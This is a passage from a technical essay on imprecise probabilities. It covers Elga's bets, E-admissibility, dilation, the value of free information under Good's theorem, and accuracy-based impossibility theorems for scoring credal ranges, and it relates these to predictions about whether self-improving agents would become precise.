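Elga notes in his errata that the worst-case rule still violates classical axioms of decision theory and sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid information. The axiom at issue is independence, which E-admissibility keeps. E-admissibility instead gives up ordering, which requires an agent to rank all its options and so includes completeness.

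In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) compared giving up independence with giving up ordering and argued for the latter. According to the *Editors' Note* that followed the article, his reason was that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices.

For example, under the worst-case rule, the purchasing agent values the coin toss between its two contracts at 50 but each contract at only 30. Replacing each contract with a guaranteed 30 lowers the value of the toss to 30, even though the agent considers each replacement as good as the original. An agent that follows E-admissibility avoids this loss if it treats options as equally good only when they have the same expected utility under every probability function in its credal set. Swapping such options leaves the toss's expected utility unchanged under each of those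 functions.

An agent that gives up ordering may end up with a worse result without ever choosing against its preferences. This happens in the pump for incomplete preferences and when the agent rejects both of Elga's bets. Seidenfeld accepted this consequence. Elga quotes him on General George Marshall, who supposedly defined a coward as someone who would refuse both sides of a bet at certain odds. Seidenfeld answered that he was sure "cowards may be rational".

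An agent that lacks ordering is easier to repair than one that follows the worst-case rule. E-admissibility only permits the harmful choices, so a designer can add a rule for choosing among the permitted options. The worst-case rule requires an agent that has bought the toss to make the losing sale to the bookmaker, so a designer would have to override the agent's preference at that point or prevent the purchase.

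### Replies on behalf of the permissive agent

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions and that Elga's standards are too strong. Among other things, they dispute that a sequence of choices is irrational whenever the agent could have made a better one. An agent deciding about B can no longer change its choice about A, so comparing the whole sequence with a better one doesn't help it decide. This is a fair defence of rejecting B, but the agent knew about B when it rejected A and could have foreseen that it might end up with nothing. Even if its choices are excusable, the agent still misses out on the $5.

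Moss (2015) compares an imprecise agent to a person in a moral dilemma. At any moment, the agent identifies with one credence in its range and acts on it, though it may later change its mind. An agent that identifies with 0.7 rejects A and accepts B, and one that identifies with 0.5 accepts both. The agent rejects both bets, and so misses the $5, only if it changes its mind between them, for example from 0.7 to 0.2. Moss thinks that rejecting both can be reasonable after a genuine change of mind. Such a change is more plausible if time has passed or the agent has made an effort to reconsider, but as Mahtani notes, Elga's bets follow each other too quickly for that.

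Lennertz (2022) considers a stricter rule, under which an agent must always act on one particular member of its credal set, and asks why that member wouldn't count as the agent's precise credence. Moss's agent can switch to another member, but until it does, it bets exactly as a precise agent would. It therefore loses the ability to turn down both sides of a bet, which is much of the reason for using a credal set to make an agent cautious.

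Defenders of resolute choice, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, argue that people who keep to their plans can satisfy their desires better than people who don't. A resolute agent that follows E-admissibility may plan to take A alone, B alone or both, since each plan is best at some credence between 0.1 and 0.8. It won't plan to reject both, because taking both is better at every credence, so it never misses the $5 that way. It still keeps its whole range of credences and may reject B if B is the only bet on offer. Mahtani considers such plans a serious option even for agents whose betting is otherwise unstable.

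Elga would say that once this agent has rejected A, it is in Sally's position and has no reason to keep its plan. That may be a good objection to a theory of perfect rationality, but a prediction about self-improving agents depends on what they can do and whether they gain by it. Thornley's rule would be enough here, because an agent that has turned down a guaranteed $5 by rejecting A may not then reject B and end up with nothing. An agent able to redesign itself could also write the plan into its successor.

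### Missing a gain and suffering a loss

An agent that rejects both bets neither gains nor loses money. Whoever offered the bets avoids the $5 loss they would have taken if the agent had accepted both, but makes no profit. A bookmaker therefore has no reason to seek out such agents to offer them this pair of bets, though he might seek out an agent that overpays for bets on coin tosses. The bets are more likely to come from two people who disagree, one too confident that it will rain and the other too confident that it won't.

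This difference affects only part of Omohundro's case. Turning down a bet uses almost no resources, so it is hardly a vulnerability in his sense. However, an agent that examines its own design has as much reason to stop missing out on $5 as to stop losing $5. Competitors that collect the money may also grow faster.

Either pressure could lead an agent to change how it handles sequences of bets, but neither gives it a reason to become precise. Looking ahead is enough under the worst-case rule, and keeping to a plan is enough under E-admissibility. Elga's case therefore supports the claim that imprecision can be costly, but does little to show that precision is the only remedy.

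### When the second bet is a surprise

These remedies work because the agent knows that both bets are coming. If it hears only about A, an agent using the worst-case rule rejects A, then also rejects B when B arrives unannounced. Thornley's rule wouldn't help an agent that follows E-admissibility either. That agent has turned down only A, which it doesn't prefer to having no bet, so it remains free to reject B.

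A precise agent takes at least one bet whether or not it knows in advance that both will be offered, because it decides on each bet independently. This is an advantage when offers are hard to foresee, but it doesn't guarantee a profit. For example, a precise agent with credence 0.8 in H takes only B and loses $10 if H is false, while the agent that rejected both bets loses nothing.

An imprecise agent may suspect that a second bet will follow. If the chance of that doesn't depend on H, the same calculation as before applies, and under the worst-case rule the agent accepts A when the chance is above 1/2. If the agent has only a range for the chance, it uses the lowest value. This caution costs it money where offers often come in matching pairs but protects it elsewhere.

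A dishonest bookmaker could also exploit the agent's reliance on the bets it expects next. He could announce both bets and withdraw B once the agent had accepted A, leaving it with a bet it would have refused if offered alone. The announcement would make no difference to a precise agent, which would accept A only if A was worth taking alone.

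## Proofs about free information and the agent that refuses it

Elga's agent learns nothing between its bets. An imprecise agent that can learn something before it bets can face a different problem, because it may be willing to pay to stay ignorant. That looks like a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that a precise agent avoids this problem under fairly broad conditions.

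### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to pick one option from a list, either now or after finding out which of several mutually exclusive results is true. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) sets out Good's assumptions and a short proof. The agent has a single probability function p and maximizes expected utility whenever it chooses. When it learns a result E, it conditionalizes, which means its new probability for any proposition is its old probability for that proposition given E. The information is free, so getting it changes neither the options nor the utility of any outcome.

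Write p_E for the probability function that the agent would have after learning E. An agent that picks now must use the same option whatever the result, so the most it can expect is

maxₐ Σ p(E) × EU(a, p_E),

where the sum runs over the possible results. An agent that learns first can pick a separate option for each result, so it can expect

Σ p(E) × maxₐ EU(a, p_E).

Let a* be the option the agent would pick now. After each result, the best option is at least as good as a*, so the second quantity is at least as large as the first. It is larger if some result with positive probability would make another option better than a*.

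For example, suppose the purchasing agent is precise and has credence 0.5 that the new supplier will deliver on time. A free report would raise that credence to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, and the agent considers both outcomes equally likely. Without the report, it orders from the new supplier and expects 50. With the report, it would order from the new supplier after good news, expecting 80, and stay with the old supplier after bad news, for 40. It therefore expects 60 if it reads the report first. Bad news would leave it with 40 instead of 50, but the theorem concerns only what the agent expects before it reads the report.

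Information is not free in Good's sense if having it spoils an outcome. Bradley and Steele mention someone who is choosing between a walk and a detective novel and would enjoy the novel less after hearing who the murderer is.

### Two tosses with an unknown connection

Good's theorem fails for some agents with credal sets. The usual example, which Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* traces to the statistician Peter Walley, uses two coin tosses. Each lands heads with probability 1/2, but whoever makes the second toss may have made it depend on the first, and the agent knows nothing about the direction or strength of that dependence.

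Let x be the probability that both tosses land heads. Since each toss is fair, x can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The probability of heads on the second toss, given heads on the first, is x divided by 1/2, or 2x. Given tails on the first, it is 1 − 2x. The agent's credal set contains a probability function for every value of x, including these three:

| How the tosses are related | Heads on second toss, before learning | After heads on first | After tails on first |
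|---|---|---|---|
| They always match (x = 1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| They are independent (x = 1/4) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| They always differ (x = 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Before the first toss, every member of the set assigns heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2. After the agent sees the first toss, these probabilities range from 0 to 1, whichever way the coin landed. Dilation occurs when the range of probabilities for a proposition widens like this whatever the result of an observation.

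The agent was never sure how the tosses were related, which makes it less odd that seeing the first is certain to make it less sure of the second. In a comment printed with *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994), the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. Before the first toss, the probability that the tosses would match ranged from 0 to 1 across the agent's set of distributions. Once the agent sees the first toss, the probability of heads on the second ranges from 0 to 1 as well.

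*Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2022) makes a similar point by measuring overall disagreement as the largest gap between the probabilities that any two members of the set assign to the same proposition. In its version of the coin example, that gap is 0.8 both before and after the observation, although the range for one proposition dilates. The paper also constructs a case in which the gap widens after every result but no proposition dilates.

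### Paying to stay ignorant

The agent can also take a bet that costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the second toss lands heads. Before the agent sees the first toss, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $1 − $0.40 = $0.10 under every member of the set, so the agent would take it. After the agent sees the first toss, the expected value ranges from −$0.40 to $0.60 across the set. Following the worst-case rule, the agent compares −$0.40 with the $0 from not betting and declines.

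A sophisticated agent that follows the worst-case rule foresees that it would decline the bet after seeing the first toss, so it values learning the result at $0 and not learning it at $0.10. It would therefore pay any amount below $0.10 to avoid seeing the toss. A bystander who had seen it could charge the agent $0.09 to keep quiet. This gives people a reason to seek out imprecise agents, which Elga's bets did not.

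Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined such cases in a 2008 article and, according to Stewart and Nielsen, called the willingness to pay not to learn "negative tuition". Bradley and Steele give a version in which 10 black and 10 white marbles are divided between two urns in an unknown way. A coin toss selects an urn, and a marble is drawn from it. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white is worth 1 at every credence. If the agent learns which urn the marble came from, the bet's value ranges from −1 to 3, so an agent using the worst-case rule would pay up to 1 not to know.

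Good's theorem applies to each member of the credal set, because each is a single probability function, but the members' agreement in favour of learning doesn't settle what the agent should do. An agent that knew the tosses always match would bet after heads and decline after tails. It would expect half of $0.60, or $0.30, from learning first, compared with $0.10 from betting blind. An agent that knew the tosses always differ would also expect $0.30, by betting only after tails. Bradley and Steele explain that each calculation assumes the agent will make the later choice using one member alone, whereas it will use a rule that takes account of all the members.

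A resolute agent avoids this problem. Before the first toss, the plan to bet whatever happens is worth $0.10 at every value of x, while the plans to bet only after heads or only after tails are each worth −$0.20 at worst. The agent therefore plans to bet either way, follows that plan after seeing the toss, and loses nothing by looking.

Agents that use the worst-case rule don't avoid all information. Suppose the purchasing agent, whose range for an on-time delivery is 0.3 to 0.7, can read a report on the new supplier that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the delivery will be on time. Good news would raise the range to about 0.63 to 0.90, so the agent would order from the new supplier. Bad news would lower it to about 0.10 to 0.37, so the agent would stay with the old one. Reading the report raises the agent's lowest expected utility from 40 to 48.8, so it would give up as much as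 8.8 units of utility to read it. The coin toss is unwelcome because the agent doesn't know how the first result bears on the second.

### When dilation occurs

Wasserman and Seidenfeld review results from their 1993 paper on how dilation depends on the way members of the set connect the proposition with the observation. If the set is closed and convex (it contains its boundary and every weighted average of its members), an observation can dilate a proposition only if the two are independent under at least one member. When dilation occurs, the proposition and a result must be negatively correlated under the members that give the proposition its lowest probability after that result, and positively correlated under those that give it its highest. In the coin example, these extremes are the members on which the tosses always match and always differ, and the independent member lies between them.

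Dilation therefore requires uncertainty about the direction of the dependence. Suppose the agent knows that the second toss matches the first with a probability between 0.52 and 1. After heads, its range for heads on the second toss is 0.52 to 1, and after tails it is 0 to 0.48. Neither range includes the original 0.5, so there is no dilation. The agent would still bet after heads and decline after tails. In the worst case, where the probability of a match is 0.52, that policy is worth half of $0.12, or $0.06, which is less than the $0.10 from betting blind. An agent following the worst-case rule would therefore pay up to $0.04 not to see the first toss. Bradley and Steele suggest that the problem cases all seem to involve dilation, but this one does not.

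It is hard for an imprecise agent to avoid dilation entirely. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that some families of credal sets never dilate, and that this depends on a set's shape, not its size. But they also proved that dilation always becomes possible once the agent can consider independent coin tosses along with whatever it is unsure about. For example, the purchasing agent could consider the proposition that a fair coin, tossed independently of the delivery, lands heads if the delivery is on time and tails if it is late. Every member of the credal set gives this a probability of 1/2. After the agent sees the coin, the range is 0.3 to 0.7, whichever way the coin landed. If a bet on the proposition costs $0.40 and pays $1, its expected value is $0.10 before the agent sees the coin and could be as low as −$0.10 afterwards, so the agent would pay not to look.

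How much this matters depends on how often an agent faces such bets. Wasserman and Seidenfeld cited real cases, including one in an expert system, for which the suggested remedy was not to gather the information that caused dilation. They had no measure of how often dilation affects the propositions people care about, and they advised statisticians neither to worry about dilation nor to dismiss it.

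### Which dependence lies behind it

Pedersen and Wheeler think that much of the alarm about dilation comes from confusion about independence. If every probability function in a credal set treats two events as independent, neither event can dilate the other. For a single probability function, two events are independent exactly when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. But with a credal set, learning one event can leave the range of probabilities for another unchanged even though some functions in the set treat the events as dependent. One event can also be irrelevant to a second in this sense while the second is relevant to the first.

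They apply the distinction to a case that has divided philosophers. Someone separately tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, then truthfully announces whether the results match. Let b be the second coin's probability of heads. Given a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is also b, so the announcement dilates the agent's credence about the fair coin from 1/2 to the whole range of possible values of b. Roger White thought this absurd and concluded that credences should be precise. James Joyce accepted the dilation because the announcement is relevant evidence.

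Pedersen and Wheeler reply that a credal set can represent the announcement as irrelevant to the fair coin, even though the fair coin's result remains relevant to whether the announcement will be a match. They support this with a betting game in which the agent wins €1 for guessing a matched result correctly and loses €1 for guessing wrongly. If the agent guesses by tossing another fair coin, its expected loss is zero whatever the bias. This shows that the agent can safely act on a probability of 1/2, but it is weaker support for believing that the announcement is irrelevant, since the announcement is informative if the bias is anything other than 1/2.

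In any case, the reply does not cover the two tosses with an unknown connection. Pedersen and Wheeler agree that dilation is reasonable there, because the agent has no grounds for ruling out dependence, and they regard it as a warning that the agent's model allows an interaction the agent does not understand. A designer of cautious agents might well want that warning, but it is a problem if the agent pays to avoid receiving it.

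### Permitting ignorance and requiring it

Unlike the worst-case rule, E-admissibility and maximality permit the agent either to bet or to decline once it has seen the first toss. This is because betting has the higher expected utility under some members of its set, and declining does under others. A sophisticated agent therefore can't predict which it will do, so it needs some way to value a future choice that its rule doesn't settle.

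Bradley and Steele work this out for maximality, the most permissive rule they consider plausible. Under each member of the set, learning has several expected utilities, one for each combination of choices the agent might later make. The rule excludes an option only if some single alternative's worst expected utility is higher than the option's best under every member. Consider the member on which the tosses always match. Learning is worth $0.30 if the agent bets after heads and declines after tails, and −$0.20 if it does the reverse. Not learning is worth $0.10, which lies between these values, so the agent may learn or may pay a small amount not to.

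They prove that this rule always permits learning free information. For any member of the set, the agent may choose the option that is best according to that member after each result. One possible value of learning is therefore the one in Good's theorem, which is at least as high as the value of not learning. Since not learning is never better in every case, it can't exclude learning. The same result holds for E-admissibility.

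Bradley and Steele use this to answer a puzzle. Paying to avoid free information seems irrational and having imprecise beliefs seems rational, yet every plausible rule for agents with imprecise beliefs sometimes allows such payments. They still accept imprecise beliefs, but weaken the requirement about information. A good rule must never require an agent to avoid free information, though it may permit this. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this weaker requirement, but the worst-case rule does not.

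Bradley and Steele's version of the rule lets the agent in the coin example pay as much as $0.25 to avoid learning the result of the toss, although the bet is worth only $0.10. Not learning would then be worth −$0.15, which is still better than the −$0.20 that learning might bring. But the agent could have looked at the toss, declined the bet and lost nothing. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) extends maximality to such choices differently, by comparing sets of later options at the agent's present probabilities. Under that version, the agent may pay no more than $0.10. How much the agent may waste thus depends on details of the rule that nobody has settled.

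Bradley and Steele doubt that any rule could do better than permit an imprecise agent to avoid free information, because such an agent must give up either ordering or independence, and giving up independence makes things worse. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a gamble that gives B if Z is true and C otherwise to one that gives A if Z is true and C otherwise. If it learns whether Z is true before choosing, it will pick A when Z is true, so it gets the gamble it likes less. A sophisticated agent foresees this and will pay to choose before learning, so that it gets the gamble it prefers.

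That argument doesn't require a credal set. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes a precise agent that refuses free information because it follows Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The example has three possible states, with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One lottery pays 2, 1 and 0 in these states, and the other pays −1, 4 and 0. With the attitude to risk that Ye assumes, the agent values the first lottery at about 0.28 and the second at about 0.14. If it learned that the third state was false, it would value them at about 1.11 and 1.22 and switch to the second. If it learned that the third state was true, both would pay nothing. The agent would rather not know, because learning would leave it with the second lottery's payoffs in every state, and it currently values those less than the first's.

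An agent that replaced its credal set with one probability function but kept this attitude to risk would still pay to avoid information. A sophisticated agent can be sure that changing its preferences will remove this cost only if the new preferences satisfy independence and use a single probability function.

### Keeping to the plan made before learning

Ye points out that the existing arguments for avoiding information all assume sophisticated choice. Information gives an agent more plans to choose from. For example, someone who hears a weather forecast can still bring an umbrella or leave it at home whatever the forecast says, but can also let the forecast decide. If the agent is certain to follow whichever plan it now considers best, the extra plans can't make it worse off by its present standard.

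Ye derives from this the principle that resolute agents should prefer the more informative of two free sources of information. One source is more informative than another if adding random noise to it could reproduce the other. For example, someone with a 90% reliable forecast can match the results of an 80% reliable one by acting against the forecast at random one time in eight. The principle covers more than Good's theorem, which compares learning something only with learning nothing.

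Ye's principle also covers decision rules that merely mark some options as permissible, provided that a permissible option stays permissible when other options are removed. The worst-case rule, E-admissibility and maximality all meet this condition. An imprecise agent that follows any of these rules can therefore welcome free information without changing its beliefs, if it can rely on itself to carry out its plan. Ye claims only that information has value for resolute agents, and takes no side on whether rational agents should be resolute.

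### Trusting one's informed self

Another group of replies concerns how an agent should now regard the beliefs it will have after learning. A natural principle for precise agents is to defer to their better-informed future selves. If an agent supposes that its future credence in rain will be 0.8, its present credence in rain, given that supposition, should also be 0.8. The principle conflicts with dilation when it is applied directly to ranges. The agent watching the two tosses knows that its range for the second will become 0 to 1, so the principle requires that range already, even though the agent knows that each toss is fair.

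Molinari therefore proposes a principle about bets instead of ranges. An agent finds a bet desirable if the bet has a positive expected value under every member of the agent's credal set. The agent trusts an expert if, supposing that the expert finds a bet desirable, the agent finds it desirable too. Molinari proves that an imprecise agent always trusts its own updated self in this sense, as long as every member gives each possibility a positive probability. If the updated agent would find a bet desirable after certain results, the bet has a positive expected value under every member given each of those results. It therefore also has a positive expected value under every member given only that one of them occurred.

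This shows that dilation does not make the agent's later beliefs untrustworthy by its current standards. Molinari acknowledges that the agent may still pay to avoid those beliefs. After the first toss, the updated agent finds neither the $0.40 bet nor the opposite side of it desirable, so the principle does not apply to the choice that causes the loss. Molinari also concedes that supporters of the worst-case rule may not accept this account of desirability.

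Another reply, which Ye mentions, upholds the value of information only for imprecise agents that follow a particular decision rule. It traces the conflict to what it calls unreflective inquiries, in which the agent revises its beliefs by a method that violates a weak principle of deference to its later self. In such an inquiry, an agent that judges each choice only by its current beliefs can do better by avoiding free information. The proposed rule therefore governs choices across time. Like resolute choice, it changes how the agent acts on its beliefs but leaves them imprecise.

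### The assumptions behind the refusal

Good's theorem depends on the kind of information. In an example that Ye takes from Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow, a precise agent looks at a distant clock whose single hand points to 1, 2, 3 or 4, evenly spaced around the dial. The agent learns only that the hand is at its actual position or one of the two next to it. The agent can bet that the position is even or that it is odd, and each bet wins $0.40 or loses $0.60. Before looking, the agent gives each position a probability of 1/4 and declines both bets.

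If the hand is at 1, the agent learns by looking that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. It also bets wrongly at each of the other positions, so a sophisticated agent would pay not to look. An agent that could tell exactly what its evidence was would avoid the loss, because only a hand at 1 produces the evidence "4, 1 or 2". The example assumes that agents can be wrong about what their own evidence is, which some philosophers accept and others reject. If agents can be wrong about this, having a single probability function and updating it in the ordinary way does not guarantee that an agent will accept free information.

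In the coin example, the agent could also avoid the problem by updating differently. Pedersen and Wheeler describe a theory by the philosopher Henry Kyburg in which an agent always uses the most precise estimate available. Such an agent could keep 1/2 for the second toss after seeing the first, and it would still take the bet. But it would no longer conditionalize, so it may ignore information that would have helped. Bradley and Steele reject this approach and keep ordinary updating for every member of the set.

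That leaves the decision rule and the way the agent plans. Molinari's results suggest a simple repair for E-admissibility, in which the agent keeps the choice it would have made without the information unless the alternative now has higher expected utility under every probability function in its set. In the coin example, neither option is better under every function after the first toss, so the agent keeps the bet, and the policy has an expected value of $0.10 under each function. In any choice between two options, learning and then following this policy has at least as high an expected utility under every function as not learning. The agent therefore no longer has a reason to pay to avoid information, and it never has to choose an option that E-admissibility forbids.

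The same policy would require an agent that follows the worst-case rule to bet when it ranks declining higher. That agent must commit to the policy before it sees the information, or it will keep paying. Refusing free information is therefore a much stronger objection to the worst-case rule than to E-admissibility, where a default for undecided cases is enough. Neither agent's remedy narrows its range of probabilities.

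## Proofs about accuracy and whether a precise credence always scores as well

Most of the drawbacks of imprecision discussed so far come from how an agent bets or plans, and a better decision rule or a binding plan removes them. Another argument against imprecision is about accuracy. If some precise credence were always closer to the truth than a range, an agent that wanted accurate beliefs would have a reason to give up its range, even if it made decisions well. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so this would support Omohundro's prediction.

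### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule penalizes a forecast according to what happens. Under the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, the penalty for a forecast x for a proposition H is (1 − x)² if H is true and x² if H is false. For example, if H is the proposition that the new supplier delivers on time, the penalty for a forecast of 0.7 is 0.09 for an on-time delivery and 0.49 for a late one.

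Suppose an agent has credence p in H and announces x. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by announcing its actual credence. With credence 0.7, it expects a penalty of 0.21 if it announces 0.7 and 0.25 if it announces 0.9. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, as here, every probability function has a better expected score, by its own probabilities, than any rival.

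The statistician Bruno de Finetti came to prefer scores to bets as a way of finding out what people believe, because betting can give people a reason to hide their opinions (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 2011, *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*). For example, a bookmaker with credence 0.50 who thinks that his customer's credence is 0.75 can profit by quoting a price of 0.70. A forecaster who faces a Brier penalty doesn't have this reason to misreport his credence, because he has no opponent.

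De Finetti also proved that a set of precise forecasts exposes someone to a guaranteed loss in betting exactly when another set has a lower total Brier penalty whatever happens. For example, the ticket buyer with credences of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation would have a lower total penalty with 0.725 and 0.275, whether or not the statement is true.

### Penalties as points in a plane

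We can compare a range with precise credences on a graph, with the penalty if H is true on the horizontal axis and the penalty if H is false on the vertical axis. A precise credence p has the coordinates ((1 − p)², p²). As p rises from 0 to 1, this point moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) along a curve that bends towards the origin and passes through (0.25, 0.25).

If a scoring rule also gives each range one number for each case, every range has a place in the same plane:

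- If the range lies on the curve, some precise credence has exactly the same penalties.
- If it lies above the curve, some precise credence has a lower penalty in both cases.
- If it lies below the curve, the range has a lower penalty than some precise credence in both cases.

Where the purchasing agent's range of 0.3 to 0.7 lies depends on the rule:

| Rule | Penalty if H is true | Penalty if H is false | Position |
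|---|---|---|---|
| Score the midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | On the curve |
| Average the penalties of the two endpoints | 0.29 | 0.29 | Above |
| Score the endpoint closer to the truth | 0.09 | 0.09 | Below |
| Score the closer endpoint and add the width of the range | 0.49 | 0.49 | Above |

Seidenfeld and colleagues consider the last two rules. Scoring the closer endpoint gives the range from 0 to 1 no penalty, so every forecaster would do best to announce that range. Adding the range's width to the penalty overcorrects, because the range from 0.25 to 0.75 then receives a penalty of 9/16 whatever happens, while a forecast of 0.5 receives 1/4.

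A smaller penalty for width does not solve the problem. If the rule adds only 0.4 times the width, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 ties with a credence of 0.5. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 does better than that credence, with a score of 0.24, and the range from 0 to 1 does worse, with a score of 0.40.

### The impossibility theorem

In a 2012 journal article, Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no adjustment of this kind can work. If an agent's uncertainty about an event is an interval, no scoring rule is strictly proper when its penalties are real numbers that vary continuously with the interval. The proof assumes that the agent's decision rule reduces to maximizing expected utility when the interval shrinks to a point, and that an agent choosing between two forecasts may pick one that does at least as well as the other whatever happens.

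The generalization by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences* (2016), drops the assumption about expected utility. It shows that six claims cannot all be true:

- Imprecision: a belief state about H is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and every closed interval is a possible state.
- Quantifiability: a real number measures how inaccurate a state is.
- Extensionality: this number depends only on the state and on whether H is true.
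- Continuity: similar intervals are similarly inaccurate.
- Admissibility: if an agent's concern for accuracy allows it to adopt one state, it also allows any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
- Strict Immodesty: a rational agent's concern for accuracy allows it to adopt only the state it is already in.

Suppose two different intervals had the same penalty if H is true. Then one would be at least as accurate as the other whether H is true or false. By Admissibility, an agent with the second interval would have to find the first acceptable, which Strict Immodesty forbids. So no two intervals can have the same penalty if H is true.

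A continuous penalty cannot be different for every interval, because an interval has two endpoints that can move separately. Suppose an interval starts as 0.3 to 0.6. Its upper end rises to 0.7, its lower end rises to 0.4, then the upper end returns to 0.6 and the lower end returns to 0.3. The penalty changes continuously along the way and finishes where it began, so two different intervals on the route must have the same penalty.

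Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also show that allowing infinite penalties or a few sudden jumps would not help. A measure that satisfied the other five claims would have to be discontinuous somewhere in every region of intervals, however small.

This theorem concerns whether a score can make every state uniquely best by its own lights. It does not prove that some precise credence always does as well as a range. For that, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler have a second theorem, which weakens Strict Immodesty to Mild Immodesty, so that a rational agent need only find its own state acceptable. In place of Admissibility, it assumes that no rational state is less accurate than some other state whatever the truth. It keeps the remaining four claims and adds three conditions:

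- If every credence in one state is closer to the truth than every credence in another, the first state has the lower penalty.
- Adding credences that are further from the truth than all the existing ones cannot make a state more accurate.
- Adding credences that are closer to the truth than all the existing ones cannot make a state less accurate.

Under these assumptions, every imprecise state gets exactly the same penalties as some precise credence between its lowest and highest values.

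### Requiring a range and permitting one

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, asks what such results imply about rationality. The paper compares a coin known to be fair with a mystery coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. The philosopher James Joyce holds that the evidence about the mystery coin requires an imprecise credence spanning that whole range, and that all rules about evidence serve the pursuit of accuracy. Schoenfield argues that Joyce cannot hold both views.

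Suppose first that accuracy is a number. Schoenfield assumes that the measure agrees with a plausible continuous measure for precise credences, and that accuracy is highest for certainty in the truth and lowest for certainty in a falsehood. The third assumption, Probabilistic Admissibility, rules out any state made up of probability functions being less accurate than a rival in one case and no more accurate in any other. If the coin lands heads, the accuracy of precise credences takes every value between the highest and the lowest, so some precise credence is exactly as accurate as the range. The two must also tie if the coin lands tails, because otherwise one of them would violate Probabilistic Admissibility. Unlike Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Schoenfield does not need to assume that the accuracy of ranges is continuous.

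A second proof allows accuracy to be something other than a number, such as a set of numbers. It applies to ranges centred on 0.5 and assumes that accuracy depends only on the propositions' truth values and the credences in them. Someone whose range for heads is 0.05 to 0.95 has the same range for tails, so these ranges are equally accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails. The same is true of a credence of 0.5. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 after heads, it would also be more accurate after tails, which Probabilistic Admissibility rules out.

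Since a precise credence is never less accurate than the range, accuracy gives no reason to require the range. Permitting the range is also a problem, because the second proof also applies in reverse. If the range is never less accurate than 0.5, accuracy cannot require a credence of 0.5 even for the fair coin. That conflicts with the Principal Principle, under which people should match their credences to the chances they know.

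Schoenfield concludes that anyone who bases rationality entirely on accuracy and keeps the Principal Principle should not even permit ranges. Such a person could then drop Probabilistic Admissibility for ranges and let precise credences score better than ranges. Someone who thinks evidence matters apart from accuracy can still accept ranges, but must admit that accuracy does not explain why they are rational.

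### More than two possibilities

These proofs cover only one proposition and its negation, a gap that Berger and Das point out in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*. Someone thinking about a coin may also have beliefs about whether it is fair. The possibilities then include "fair and heads", "fair and tails" and two more in which the coin is biased one way or the other. A range of credences and a precise state could score equally in the first possibility and differently in the rest, with neither scoring better overall.

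Berger and Das close most of this gap, which strengthens the case against imprecision. They measure the accuracy of the credences in each proposition separately, and assume that these measurements determine the accuracy of the whole state. On that assumption, they conclude that for every imprecise state, some precise state is equally accurate, and that precise states are more accurate than many of the imprecise states that vague evidence seems to permit.

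The three suppliers competing for one contract show how a range can score worse than a precise credence. Suppose the agent's range for each supplier is 0 to 1, and the measure scores this range like a credence of 0.5. The total Brier penalty is 0.75 whoever wins, whereas a credence of 1/3 in each supplier gives about 0.67. Scoring the range like 1/3 instead would remove this difference. But with only two suppliers, the total penalty would then be about 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a credence of 1/2 in each, so no single value matches the precise credence in both cases.

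This makes the accuracy argument stronger than one that shows only a tie, but it depends on scoring propositions one at a time. The agent knows that exactly one supplier will win, and three separate ranges from 0 to 1 do not express that. A defender of ranges could say that a measure of accuracy should take account of the whole set of probability functions, though Berger and Das think their own assumptions are hard to reject.

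### Which assumption to give up

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drop Strict Immodesty, the requirement that a rational person consider every other belief state worse than their own. An experimenter who wants honest answers needs a score under which answering honestly is the only optimal choice, but it does not follow that rational people must meet this requirement. Joyce argued that beliefs undermine themselves if they imply that some other state is more accurate. This is a reason not to consider another state better than one's own, but a person could still consider another state equally good.

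They accept that every range then ties with a precise credence, because they think the quality of the evidence is the reason for having a range. They imagine a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, and someone who believes it only because he thinks all nineteenth-century presidents did. The two are equally accurate on this point, though the historian has better evidence. This reply suits a cautious agent well, since the agent can use a range to decide when to ask for help even if the range makes it no more accurate.

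Joyce would give up Quantifiability, the assumption that inaccuracy can be measured by a single number, for imprecise states. If a credence is indeterminate between 1/3 and 2/3, its Brier penalty might be indeterminate between 1/9 and 4/9. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that the same reasoning applies to precise credences about several subjects. Someone may be accurate about the weather in Seattle and inaccurate about where Munich is, and no neutral method combines the two into one number. They add that without a numerical measure of accuracy, Joyce would lose many of the accuracy arguments for the rules of probability.

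Seidenfeld and colleagues also give up the single number, but for the practical purpose of getting honest reports. They score the lower and upper ends of a range separately and compare forecasts by the second score only if they tie on the first. The lower end r receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if H is true and 1 + r² if H is false. The extra 1 makes the lowest probability of H in the forecaster's set always the worst case, so an agent following the worst-case rule does best by announcing that probability. A similar penalty elicits the upper end.

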